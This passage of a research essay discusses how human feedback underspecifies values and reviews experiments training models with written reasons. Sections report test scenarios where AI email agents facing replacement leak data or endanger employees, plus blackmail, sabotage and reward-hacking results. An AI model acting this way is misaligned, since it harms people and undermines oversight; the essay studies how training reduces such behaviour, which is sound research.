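AI Impacts, in *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* ("x-risk" means a threat to humanity's whole future), gives an example with people instead of models. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a terrible loss. AI Impacts adds that people might agree after enough reflection,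 but the utilitarian's and the Christian's work on poverty would not have revealed the difference in advance.

The example also weakens the case for optimism about catastrophes. The Christian considers replacing all humans a catastrophe, while this utilitarian finds it attractive, so a system may need the disputed weights to tell whether the option is a catastrophe.

### Whether value is fragile

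In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that mistakes about intrinsic values can be disastrous. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery, love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure that such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would.

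The claim that human values are fragile is different from the claim that they are complex. Yudkowsky's entry *Complexity of value* defines complexity as the idea that, to act well without learning anything more from people, an AI system would need a large amount of information about what to want. Something can contain a lot of information and still tolerate small errors, as a photograph does when a few pixels change.

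De Font-Reaulx's formula helps to show which omissions would matter. If an instrumental value is missing, a system can work it out from the value it serves. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* makes a similar point, and suggests that autonomy is one of many things people value only for their usefulness. If that is true of most items on a list of human values, fewer omissions could ruin the future.

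Boredom is a good test of this reply because even a system with no intrinsic dislike of repetition would try new things to find better options. But Yudkowsky expects that it would explore only as much as was efficient and then spend most of its time repeating the best option it had found. Novelty for its own sake and novelty as a source of information are therefore another pair of goods that usually come together, but not once a system has little left to learn.

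Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that Yudkowsky's examples set a whole component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. Leaving out the nose makes a drawing of a face badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might do this, but image models trained on many photographs rarely do. Grace thinks that someone writing down human values by hand might forget boredom, whereas a system that learned them from plenty of data would probably come much closer. She can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

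The discovery example supports her claim about small errors. Let f be the value of the feeling and 10 − f the value of the discovery. The simulation then scores f − 1 and the job scores 2, so the simulation is better only when f is above 3. If the person's true f is 2.9 and the model's is 3.1, the model wrongly picks the simulation, but the person is only 0.1 worse off. If the true f is 0 and the model's is 8, the person is 3 worse off, which is more than the job was worth.

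Grace's argument is weaker on why the errors should be small. She expects them to shrink with more data, but more options in which the feeling and the discovery occur together would not constrain f any further. Good pictures of faces show that a model can produce more of what its training photographs contained. They don't establish that the errors will be small for an option that separates two goods for the first time, because such an option is off-distribution.

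She has another argument that does not require small errors. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions after long reflection depending on accidents along the way. If an AI system's values fell within that range, she argues, the result need be no worse than a future shaped by some other human. Training runs might then extend values differently without causing a disaster. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues in reply to Yudkowsky that developers don't need to build systems that pursue long-term goals and optimise extremely hard, though it grants that even minor flaws could be a problem in such systems.

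Yudkowsky's conclusion that the future would contain almost nothing of worth requires only one serious error about an intrinsic value, but it also requires that a system with that error controls the future and that nobody corrects the error. Grace can rule this out by accuracy alone only if the errors are small for every good that new options might separate, including goods that the training data never separated. De Font-Reaulx needs very little to support the claim that people's aversion to most catastrophes is predictable, but to predict their values for all new options, he needs evidence that determines their intrinsic values and a way to handle their false beliefs.

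The inference from classifiers requires less than Yudkowsky's conclusion does. It requires only that training runs produce models whose weights differ as much as those of Models A and B, and that these models then face an option like the simulation. The models would disagree about that option even if people could live well with either choice.

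## How much a sentence of feedback rules out compared with a label

The person in the discovery example could say, "I would rather make a real discovery and never know it than only feel that I had made one." That one remark would rule out Model A, which puts most of the value on the feeling, while no number of choices between familiar options could. If people often give reasons like this, human feedback may leave far fewer equal-fit models than a classifier's labels do.

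### Counting bits and counting hypotheses

A message chosen from K equally likely alternatives carries log₂ K bits of information, and the average is lower if some alternatives are more likely than others. A label from K classes therefore carries at most log₂ K bits on average, which is 1.58 bits for the three labels in BERT's fine-tuning data. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit on average, and only 0.47 if the learner could already predict the choice with 90% confidence. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gives this limit as a reason learning from comparisons often takes thousands of them.

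A sentence can carry much more information than a label. Ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry at most about 100 bits, though real sentences carry less because each word makes the others easier to predict.

These ceilings are misleading because they count all information, whether or not it is relevant. A sentence about the weather may carry dozens of bits, none of them about anyone's values. A million comparisons between familiar options may carry hundreds of thousands of bits and still leave the learner unable to tell Model A from Model B. The relevant measure for underspecification is how many of the hypotheses that fit the data equally well a message eliminates. If N equally likely hypotheses fit the data and the message leaves M of them, the learner gains log₂(N/M) bits about which one is right.

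### Seven rules that fit every label

Suppose people label ways of life as good or bad. Every life they call good is freely chosen, enjoyable and admired by others, and every life they call bad is none of these. A model has to learn which of these features a good life requires. It could be any one of them, any two or all three, so there are seven possible rules, and all seven fit every label.

| Feedback | Rules left | Information about the rule |
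|---|---|---|
| Any number of labels on familiar lives | 7 | 0 bits |
| "Partly because it was freely chosen" | 4 | 0.81 bits |
| "Only because it was freely chosen" | 1 | 2.81 bits |

A feedback sentence with "partly" leaves open whether a good life also has to be enjoyable, admired or both. A sentence of the same length with "only" rules out both requirements.

A label could rule out as much as a sentence if people could judge the right option. If they called a life good that was freely chosen but neither enjoyable nor admired, only the rule that requires free choice and nothing else would remain, and the label would provide 2.81 bits. This is consistent with the one-bit limit, which applies to the average. The label "bad" would leave six rules and provide only 0.22 bits, so the average over the seven rules is 0.59 bits. A sentence has the advantage that a speaker can use it to make a distinction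 that isn't reflected in any option in the training data.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this way of counting in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their setting, an agent tries actions and receives feedback in words, but never sees its reward. It discards hypotheses about the task that conflict with the feedback. They measure a task's difficulty by the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, at each step, hypotheses that agree with all the feedback so far can still disagree about the next action's reward.

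In one of their examples, the agent has to find a hidden solution with L steps, each with S possibilities. The last column of the table ignores constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Four steps, ten possibilities each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 4 |
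| The full solution | constant | 1 |

How much a sentence of feedback helps depends on what it contains. Xu and colleagues prove only that, in general, learning from words is no harder than learning from rewards if the words distinguish hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses the same measure to argue for training language models on written critiques of their answers as well as on scores.

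The theory requires that the true hypothesis be among those the agent considers, that the agent be able to interpret the feedback, and that the feedback on average fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. Each of these conditions can fail when the feedback is about human values.

### A feature that nobody has mentioned

Suppose the example has a fourth feature, which is that the person can later leave this way of life. So far, every life, good or bad, has had this feature, so nobody has had a reason to think about it. Each of the seven rules now has a second version that also requires the fourth feature, and all fourteen fit every label. The sentence "Partly because it was freely chosen" leaves eight of them.

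Taken literally, "only because it was freely chosen" still leaves one rule. But the speaker has never seen a life that a person could not leave, and probably meant "only" in contrast to enjoyment and admiration. On that reading two rules remain, depending on whether the person must also be able to leave, and they give different answers about someone who freely chooses an irreversible change to their own mind. With ten features that nobody has noticed, the same sentence leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rules.

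One more sentence would settle the matter, but somebody has to think of the question first. Language therefore helps most with distinctions people already have in mind, such as that between a discovery and the feeling of discovery, which philosophers have discussed for decades. It helps least when an option differs from familiar ones in a way nobody has imagined.

### Explanations when the features separate

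*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that closely resembles the three-feature example. A simulated agent had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent couldn't tell from the reward which of these mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

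Agents that learned from rewards alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents also learned to predict short explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. When tested without explanations, those agents chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time, although all agents had been trained with the same rewards. This is direct evidence that words can determine off-distribution behaviour that the rewards leave open.

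Strictly, an explanation that mentions shape is closer to "partly" than to "only", because it doesn't rule out that colour matters too. The agents probably disregarded colour because they tended to rely on few features. The experiment was also small, with three training runs per condition, and the explanations were written by a program that had access to the relevant features.

In a version of the task where only one feature was relevant at a time, some agents learned to reconstruct everything they saw. They did worse than agents that learned from explanations without reconstruction, even though reconstruction gives a learner far more data than a short explanation does.

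A sentence that logically excludes a rule may not stop a trained model from following it. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) prompted GPT-3 models with labelled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. Given only these examples, the models strongly favoured some features, such as the sentiment of a text over its punctuation. A written instruction could often shift them towards the other feature, but strong biases were hard to overcome.

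### Turning words into a constraint on a reward function

A system that learns a reward function needs a procedure for getting from words to rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one that treats every kind of feedback as a choice. The person picks c from a set C of things they could have said or done, and a grounding function ψ translates each into behaviour by the robot. The probability of the choice, if the person's reward function is r, is

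P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every c′ in C.

A higher β means the person more reliably makes the best choice. When ψ(c) covers several behaviours, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the person's choice which reward functions are likely.

If C contains two answers and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison divides the possible weights in two and, if the person makes no mistakes, eliminates one side. But it doesn't narrow the weight of a feature that both options share. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, two routes lead to the same goal, and one crosses a rug. The person's choice shows whether the rug matters but not whether the goal does.

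ψ maps an instruction such as "avoid the rug" to every route that stays off the rug. How much the instruction reveals depends on what else the person could have said. Suppose that crossing the rug has a reward of −2 if the person minds and 0 if they don't, that going around always has a reward of 0, and that the robot considers both cases equally likely. The person could otherwise say only "go any way you like", and half of all routes cross the rug. With β = 5, someone who minds almost always says "avoid the rug", while someone who doesn't mind gives each instruction equally often. After hearing "avoid the rug", the robot is 67% confident that the person minds. If the robot assumes that the person could also have said "cross the rug", someone who doesn't mind would say "avoid the rug" only a third of the time, and the robot's confidence rises to 75%.

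### What speakers convey in practice

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment with unrestricted language that paired 104 teachers with 104 learners. The learner steered a robot that collected coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and the teacher sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, gave descriptions such as "the light-blue squares are high valued" in about a third, and pointed to something the learner should have done in 6%.

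The researchers then built artificial learners. One of them extracts from each message a sentiment score ζ and a list f of the features the message concerns, then looks for reward weights w such that ζ ≈ f·w. It applies praise to the shapes the robot has just collected, and a description to the feature described.

With live human teachers, a learner that took messages literally scored 34.7% of the possible maximum. A second learner, which also assumed that features mentioned without sentiment are good and that features the teacher leaves out are worth less, scored 42.8%. Human learners scored 44.3%, though they could also see their running score. When the second learner received only one type of message, it scored 58.2% from descriptions, 50.4% from praise and criticism, and 31.7% from messages about what it should have done.

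The assumption about features a teacher doesn't mention probably helped because the teachers knew everything in the game. If we applied it to the unmentioned fourth feature in the ways-of-life example, we would be deciding the question without any evidence from people.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied when people describe what is valuable instead of telling a learner what to do. In 2,772 messages, 99 participants advised tourists on picking mushrooms. Participants preferred to tell the tourist to pick a particular mushroom if the tourist would visit only the patch in view. They preferred to describe a feature's value if the tourist would go on to patches the participant couldn't see. A learner that inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned an average reward of 0.94 on future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the messages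 literally.

Descriptions help in new situations because they are about the reward function rather than a single action. They can also refer to things that aren't present, so a guide can warn about poisonous mushrooms before the learner encounters any. This gives descriptions an advantage over labels when an option is unprecedented. But the guides knew the value of every feature, and nobody knows that about a way of life no one has tried.

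*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a person's preferences a learner can recover from messages. One player received preferences about eight features of flights, such as price and airline, and described which of three flights they wanted. Each feature's preference could take five values, which gave 5⁸, or 390,625, possible sets of preferences. The researchers collected 2,568 messages and tested whether a model could then pick the best flight from new random sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

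A model using only the flight the person meant was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for one using only what the words revealed about preferences and 59.1% for one using both. Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly would have given 60.2%. The words were therefore more informative than the choices, but the two together still left most of the preferences uncertain.

Speakers kept mentioning the same strong preferences, so later messages added less information, while each further choice gave some evidence about features that nobody had mentioned. Even speakers who tried to list everything they wanted left their trade-offs unclear.

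The remark about discovery shows that trade-offs matter for unprecedented options. It implies that f, the value of the feeling out of 10, is below 5, but the simulation scores higher than the research job whenever f is above 3. A model with f = 2 would choose the research job and one with f = 4 would choose the simulation, though both are consistent with the remark. A speaker could give a number instead, but few people know their own values that precisely.

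### Who interprets the words

Language replaces part of the ambiguity it removes from the reward function with ambiguity about what the words mean. "Partly because it was freely chosen" leaves four possible rules if "partly" allows free choice to be the whole reason. A listener who reasons that the speaker would have said "only" in that case rules out that possibility, which leaves three. Jeon and colleagues' formula can represent this reasoning, but it requires a set of alternatives and a grounding function, which the speaker doesn't supply.

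Large language models now often do this work. Hwang and colleagues trained a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. If the instruction is just "stay away", their system prompts a language model to compare a demonstration with the shortest path and complete the instruction, for example as "stay away from the laptop". A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward model if its score changes.

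This resembles running a contrastive stress test throughout training, with the expected result taken from a sentence. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, and used up to 4.7 times less data. However, if the language model wrongly marks the person's position as irrelevant, the penalty will teach the robot to ignore where people are.

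A language model that interprets feedback has strong priors from pretraining about what people mean, and these usually help. But pretraining leaves some of these priors arbitrary, so the same remark about what makes life worth living might have a somewhat different effect when Llama interprets it than when Gemma does.

The words in a sentence of feedback can lack a settled meaning in unfamiliar cases. People agree about most cases of free choice, but they may not agree about whether someone freely chose a life if a treatment made them want it. If "freely chosen" has three readings that coincide in every familiar case, then "only because it was freely chosen" leaves three possible rules instead of one. Further explanation can narrow these down, but each new word may have the same problem.

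### Reasons that are wrong

The more hypotheses a sentence rules out, the more damage it does if it is false. Someone who sincerely believes that they value a life only because it was freely chosen may also care a great deal about whether it is enjoyed. Since enjoyment and free choice have always gone together in their experience, nothing would have exposed the mistake. A learner that fully trusts the sentence discards the true rule, and no later feedback can bring it back.

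A learner can guard against this by trusting the speaker less. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to "only because it was freely chosen" being true and splits the rest equally among the other six rules. The sentence then provides 1.57 bits instead of 2.81, which is still more than any label on a familiar life could provide. But the learner needs a basis for the 80%, and familiar choices can't show how reliable people's reasons are if every reason predicts the same choices.

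### Critiques reduced to a score

Many reward models are now generative, meaning they write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Training usually rewards the model whenever its pick matches the person's. With only two answers, a model that writes a worthless critique will still make the right pick about half the time, and training then reinforces the critique along with the pick. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a misconception to expect sound reasoning to follow from correct picks.

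Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to teach such models from critiques that people wrote. These are expensive, so only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs had one. A large language model turned the human critiques into rubrics, which are lists of points that a good critique of those two answers should cover. A helper model learned to write rubrics for other pairs and to mark each point as covered, missing or misstated. If a critique covers m points, misses u and misstates e, its score is

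q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

The reward model receives 0 for a wrong pick and 1 + λq for a correct one, where λ sets how much the critique counts.

Reducing the critique to a number discards much of what the person wrote. On a six-point rubric, a critique that covers three points and misses three scores 6/9, and one that covers four and misstates two scores 8/12, so both get 0.67. Nobody can tell from the score which points were wrong or what the person thought about them. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this loss, and they keep the detail only when the reward model picks wrongly in every attempt at a pair. They then show the model the marked rubric and have it try again.

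Their method improved results on all seven benchmarks they used, with models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. Two of the benchmarks come from the same collections as some of the training data. The results also don't show how the models would handle a case where two criteria give different answers for the first time.

For the 48,000 pairs without a human critique, the helper model learned to write rubrics that gave higher scores to critiques with correct picks. If two criteria always favour the same answer in those pairs, the picks can't show which criterion belongs in the rubric. The human critiques of the other pairs might, but only if someone mentioned the difference.

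## Fine-tuning experiments with written reasons

A sentence can rule out interpretations that no label can, but this helps a developer only if training gets the model to act on the sentence. In 2026 several groups tested whether training does this. Most of them fine-tuned models on examples of good behaviour, called demonstrations, and varied the accompanying written explanations.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

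In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The chats are consistent with an assistant that prefers these cheeses because they are affordable, because they are American, or only because of its taste in cheese.

Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues added a stage called midtraining, in which a base model keeps learning to predict text, now from documents the developer has chosen. They wrote two model specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They generated a varied set of documents about each spec and trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

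The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were identical, so they can't explain the difference and must be consistent with more than one underlying value. This supports the second premise of the inference, that models can fit the same feedback and still judge new options differently. It also shows that a developer can influence the outcome by writing down the intended reason.

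However, the copies differed because the researchers gave them different documents, not because of a random seed, so the result doesn't show how far separate runs would diverge without any documents. Li and colleagues did train each version with four seeds, and plotted the average with an error bar of one standard error. For four runs, the standard error is half the standard deviation, so single runs typically lie about twice as far from the average as the bar reaches. The averages also cover many questions and could hide disagreement about particular items, as averages did for the ResNet-50 runs.

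### The cheese test on six models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese test on six models from different developers. They had to reconstruct part of the method because some of the data and scoring code was not public.

A model might favour American things simply because its documents were full of pro-American text. The documents would then have changed its opinions directly, without affecting what it learned from the cheese chats. To separate these effects, Baines and colleagues compared four versions of each model. If T is how often a version shows the value, the extra effect of combining documents and chats is

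T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model picks the affordable option 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the chats alone, 60% with the documents alone, and 65% with both. The extra effect is zero, because the 15-point gain from both equals the 5 points from the chats plus the 10 from the documents. If the model picked the affordable option 80% of the time with both, the extra effect would be 15 points, and the documents would have changed what the model learned from the chats.

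Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra effect was 16 points for America in Llama and 20 points for affordability in Nemo, a model from Mistral, but neither model showed a clear effect for the other value. Each version came from a single training run, so the seed may account for some of this variation. The base model may also affect which explanations the documents can establish. Either way, the written reasons did not reliably determine how these models extended the preferences.

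### An email agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues also applied their method to a more serious problem, in which a language model works as a company's email agent and encounters information that the company may replace it. The model could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The researchers wrote a spec about how a model should regard its own replacement. It explains, for example, how fear of shutdown can distort a model's judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. The demonstrations were short conversations in which the model reasons in writing and then answers a single message. The test was off-distribution because it involved long inputs, tool use and a temptation that the model had to discover.

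The table shows how often the models took the harmful action. The re-measured figures come from Baines and colleagues, who tested the trained models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
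| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Adding documents to the same demonstrations greatly reduced harmful choices in Qwen2.5 but only slightly reduced them in Qwen3, where the demonstrations alone had already achieved most of the reduction. Training on documents alone was much less effective than training on both. The documents also helped when the demonstrations contained no written reasoning. Models trained that way took the harmful action less often than models trained on demonstrations with reasoning but no documents.

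Baines and colleagues then retrained Qwen2.5 with their own version of the code. Of the model's choices, 44% were harmful after training on demonstrations only and 6% after training on documents as well, both within about four points of the released models. The documents changed the average on this test by about 40 points, far more than whatever varied between the original training and the retraining.

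More demonstrations can make the documents less important. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result when it was also trained on the documents. But on Qwen3, large numbers of demonstrations with written reasoning brought harmful choices close to zero even without the documents. Those demonstrations also contain reasons, so this doesn't show that examples of good behaviour would be enough without explanation. Each result came from a single seed, and the test can't distinguish between two methods once both score near zero.

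### Rules, subrules and reasons

The documents add both reasons and a lot of extra text, so the comparison above can't show which helped. Li and colleagues therefore compared three specs with the same five rules. One spec stated only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the spec with reasons. The models trained on the three specs received the same amount of midtraining and fine-tuning data.

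Adding either subrules or reasons to the rules reduced harmful choices. Reasons were more effective than subrules against one error, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, the rate of this error was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

One explanation is that several readings of a rule can fit both its wording and its usual applications. A subrule excludes the readings its author foresaw, whereas a reason can also exclude others that would defeat the rule's purpose. If so, reasons should have a larger advantage on unprecedented options, since nobody could have written subrules for them. But this experiment didn't test such options, since the researchers already knew about the problem of AI agents resisting replacement and chose the content of their main spec to address it.

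### The same refusals with better reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put the reasons into the demonstrations themselves. They wanted to stop the company's Claude models from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in tests that gave the models the chance.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turns down a similar temptation. This reduced harmful choices only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using extra instructions, for example to be honest and to think carefully about the role of AI, and removed the instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant also turned down the temptation, but it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. The best of these datasets reduced harmful choices to about 3%. The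 results were similar when all the datasets had the same number of transcripts.

The reasons may not have been the only difference. The instructions could also have changed the tone of the answers or what the assistant did instead of the harmful act.

Training worked even when the assistant didn't demonstrate the action. In another dataset, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and 3 million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of improved refusals. The effect depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, the trained model made harmful choices in 19% of cases.

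Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that act well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

### Stories about good and bad AI systems

Documents about AI behaviour can also affect a model without explaining any particular demonstrations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and other documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in one version of these documents and badly in the other.

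The models then answered questions with two options. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own values. The base model without extra documents chose the bad option 45% of the time, the model with good examples 9%, and the model with bad examples 51%. On questions with no matching documents, the good examples reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, and the bad examples made no difference.

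Some of the effect survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the rates were 9% for the model with good examples and 34% for the one without extra documents. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining with other seeds, so they couldn't measure how much of such a gap might come from the seed.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested these documents on a larger model, about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on a similar amount of the bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and other questions.

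On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. According to OpenAI, the harm from the bad examples tended to disappear after reasoning training. The effects did not carry over reliably to more realistic tests. On most conversation tests, the copies with good and bad examples scored about the same, and neither did worse than the copy without extra documents. The copy with bad examples did better on a test about concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that might lead a model to cheat, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

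This is a negative result for the documents OpenAI used, but it doesn't refute the results of Li and colleagues. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its models saw no demonstrations of good behaviour for the documents to explain. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone did much less than documents and demonstrations together. The documents OpenAI used also differed in content, because they gave an AI's reasons for particular choices but didn't set out one body of principles for the model to follow.

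Li and colleagues also do not refute OpenAI's finding, because they fine-tuned on demonstrations and did not follow this with long reasoning training. The reinforcement learning that preserved the gains at Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems that had little to do with values. A fair comparison would train a model on a spec, the reasons for it and matching demonstrations, and then apply OpenAI's reasoning training.

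### A charter for trading ships

Baines and colleagues built a simpler setting in which they could make the demonstrations agree or conflict with the documents. The model chooses crews for trading voyages. One set of documents describes AI clerks who follow a charter and choose crews by qualifications and whose turn it is. Another describes clerks who choose the cheapest crews to maximise profit. In 8,192 demonstrations, both methods pick the same crews, so the demonstrations fit both equally well.

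The experiment tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on voyages where the two methods give different answers. The model chose the charter's crew in 90% of cases after fine-tuning on the charter documents, 5% after fine-tuning on the profit documents, and 37% after fine-tuning on unrelated documents. This is the same effect as in the cheese test, but larger and with a clearer control.

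Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit. The model with the charter documents chose the charter's crew in only 13% of cases, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. They conclude that the effects of midtraining are brittle.

The two-weight model suggests a less surprising explanation, since a single labelled case of (1, 0) was enough to determine both weights. Here, choosing the cheapest crew still fits every demonstration, but following the charter no longer does. The documents had influenced the choice between the two methods when both fitted equally well, and the new demonstrations made one fit better.

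If no familiar option separates two values, accurate human feedback could not contain demonstrations like these. But people make mistakes and disagree, so some of their judgments will favour one value over the other by accident. When Baines and colleagues used demonstrations of which 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, both sets of documents had weaker effects. Noisy feedback might therefore weaken the effect of a written reason even if the feedback contains no consistent evidence against that reason.

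### Clauses that nobody demonstrated

The same setting can test whether a model follows written rules that its demonstrations never involve. For this test, all the demonstrations followed the charter, but only five of its seven clauses ever decided the answer. On voyages that depended on the other two clauses, GLM followed the charter in 53% of cases if it had trained on the charter documents and in 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

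These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. That condition is more relevant to unprecedented options, because a developer can't give worked examples of a case nobody has imagined.

Fine-tuning can even make models less likely to follow rules that the demonstrations leave out. In another experiment, the documents described an invented programming language, and the demonstrations used only four of eight rules. On problems that called for the other four, GLM used the right rule 75% of the time before fine-tuning on these demonstrations and 50% afterwards. The models may have learned to write code in the style of the demonstrations, which never used those rules.

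The fine-tuning method also mattered. Baines and colleagues trained a different Gemma model on the ambiguous voyages with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised its use of the charter by only 8 points. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Both reinforcement learning and the content of the documents may therefore have contributed to the fading that OpenAI observed.

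### Knowing a reason and acting on it

The 164 contrary demonstrations hardly changed how the GLM model described the charter. It recalled the clauses as well as before, and its answers in conversation still favored following rules over making a profit. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change in its choices.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports a similar gap from training Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of positive traits. The early midtrained models could state the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After several weeks without good results, the researchers got midtraining to improve behaviour on most of their four tests. Fine-tuning on conversations that displayed the traits helped on all four.

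Text can also fail to change what a model learns from bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score. Models that learn to do this can become harmful in unrelated ways. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find the flaws. The documents did not protect the model from becoming harmful in unrelated ways.

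### How new the new cases were

The new domains in these experiments were absent from the fine-tuning data but familiar to people. Anyone can find out whether a print costs less than an oil painting or a bus ride less than a taxi, so Li and colleagues could check whether a model had correctly extended the preference for affordable things. The email agent faced a decision unlike its demonstrations, but people readily agree that it shouldn't endanger an employee to save itself. Though the trading world was invented, its charter determines exactly one answer whenever a crew qualifies.

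An unprecedented option has no such known answer, and the text may not determine one either. In the cheese test, Li and colleagues wanted the model to learn to prefer affordable, accessible things over expensive, scarce ones. In most markets, cheap things are also easy to get. But suppose a new treatment greatly extended people's lives and was free, yet only a thousand people could ever receive it. It would be both affordable and scarce. Two models trained on the same documents could disagree about how good it was, just as two models trained only on the cheese chats could disagree about art.

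## Whether larger models agree more

Most of the seed comparisons so far used models that are small by 2026 standards, and there is a simple argument that larger ones would disagree less. A language model that predicted text perfectly would give every possible next word its true probability, so two perfect models would give the same probabilities whatever their seeds. If models approach perfect prediction as they grow, the differences between their probabilities should shrink.

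However, this argument covers only contexts that occur in the source of the training text. A model could predict that text perfectly and still do anything in a context that never occurs there, such as a detailed description of an unprecedented option. Different developers also train on different text. A model that perfectly predicted what people write would also reproduce their mistakes.

Three claims should be kept separate: that copies of the same model trained with different seeds agree more as size grows, that models from different developers also agree more as size grows, and that what the models agree on is right.

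### Copies of one model

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared copies of Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds at each size. At 4,662 points in a sample of text, they measured how far two copies' probabilities for the next word were apart. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

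KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s)·log(p(s)/q(s)), where the sum runs over every possible next word s.

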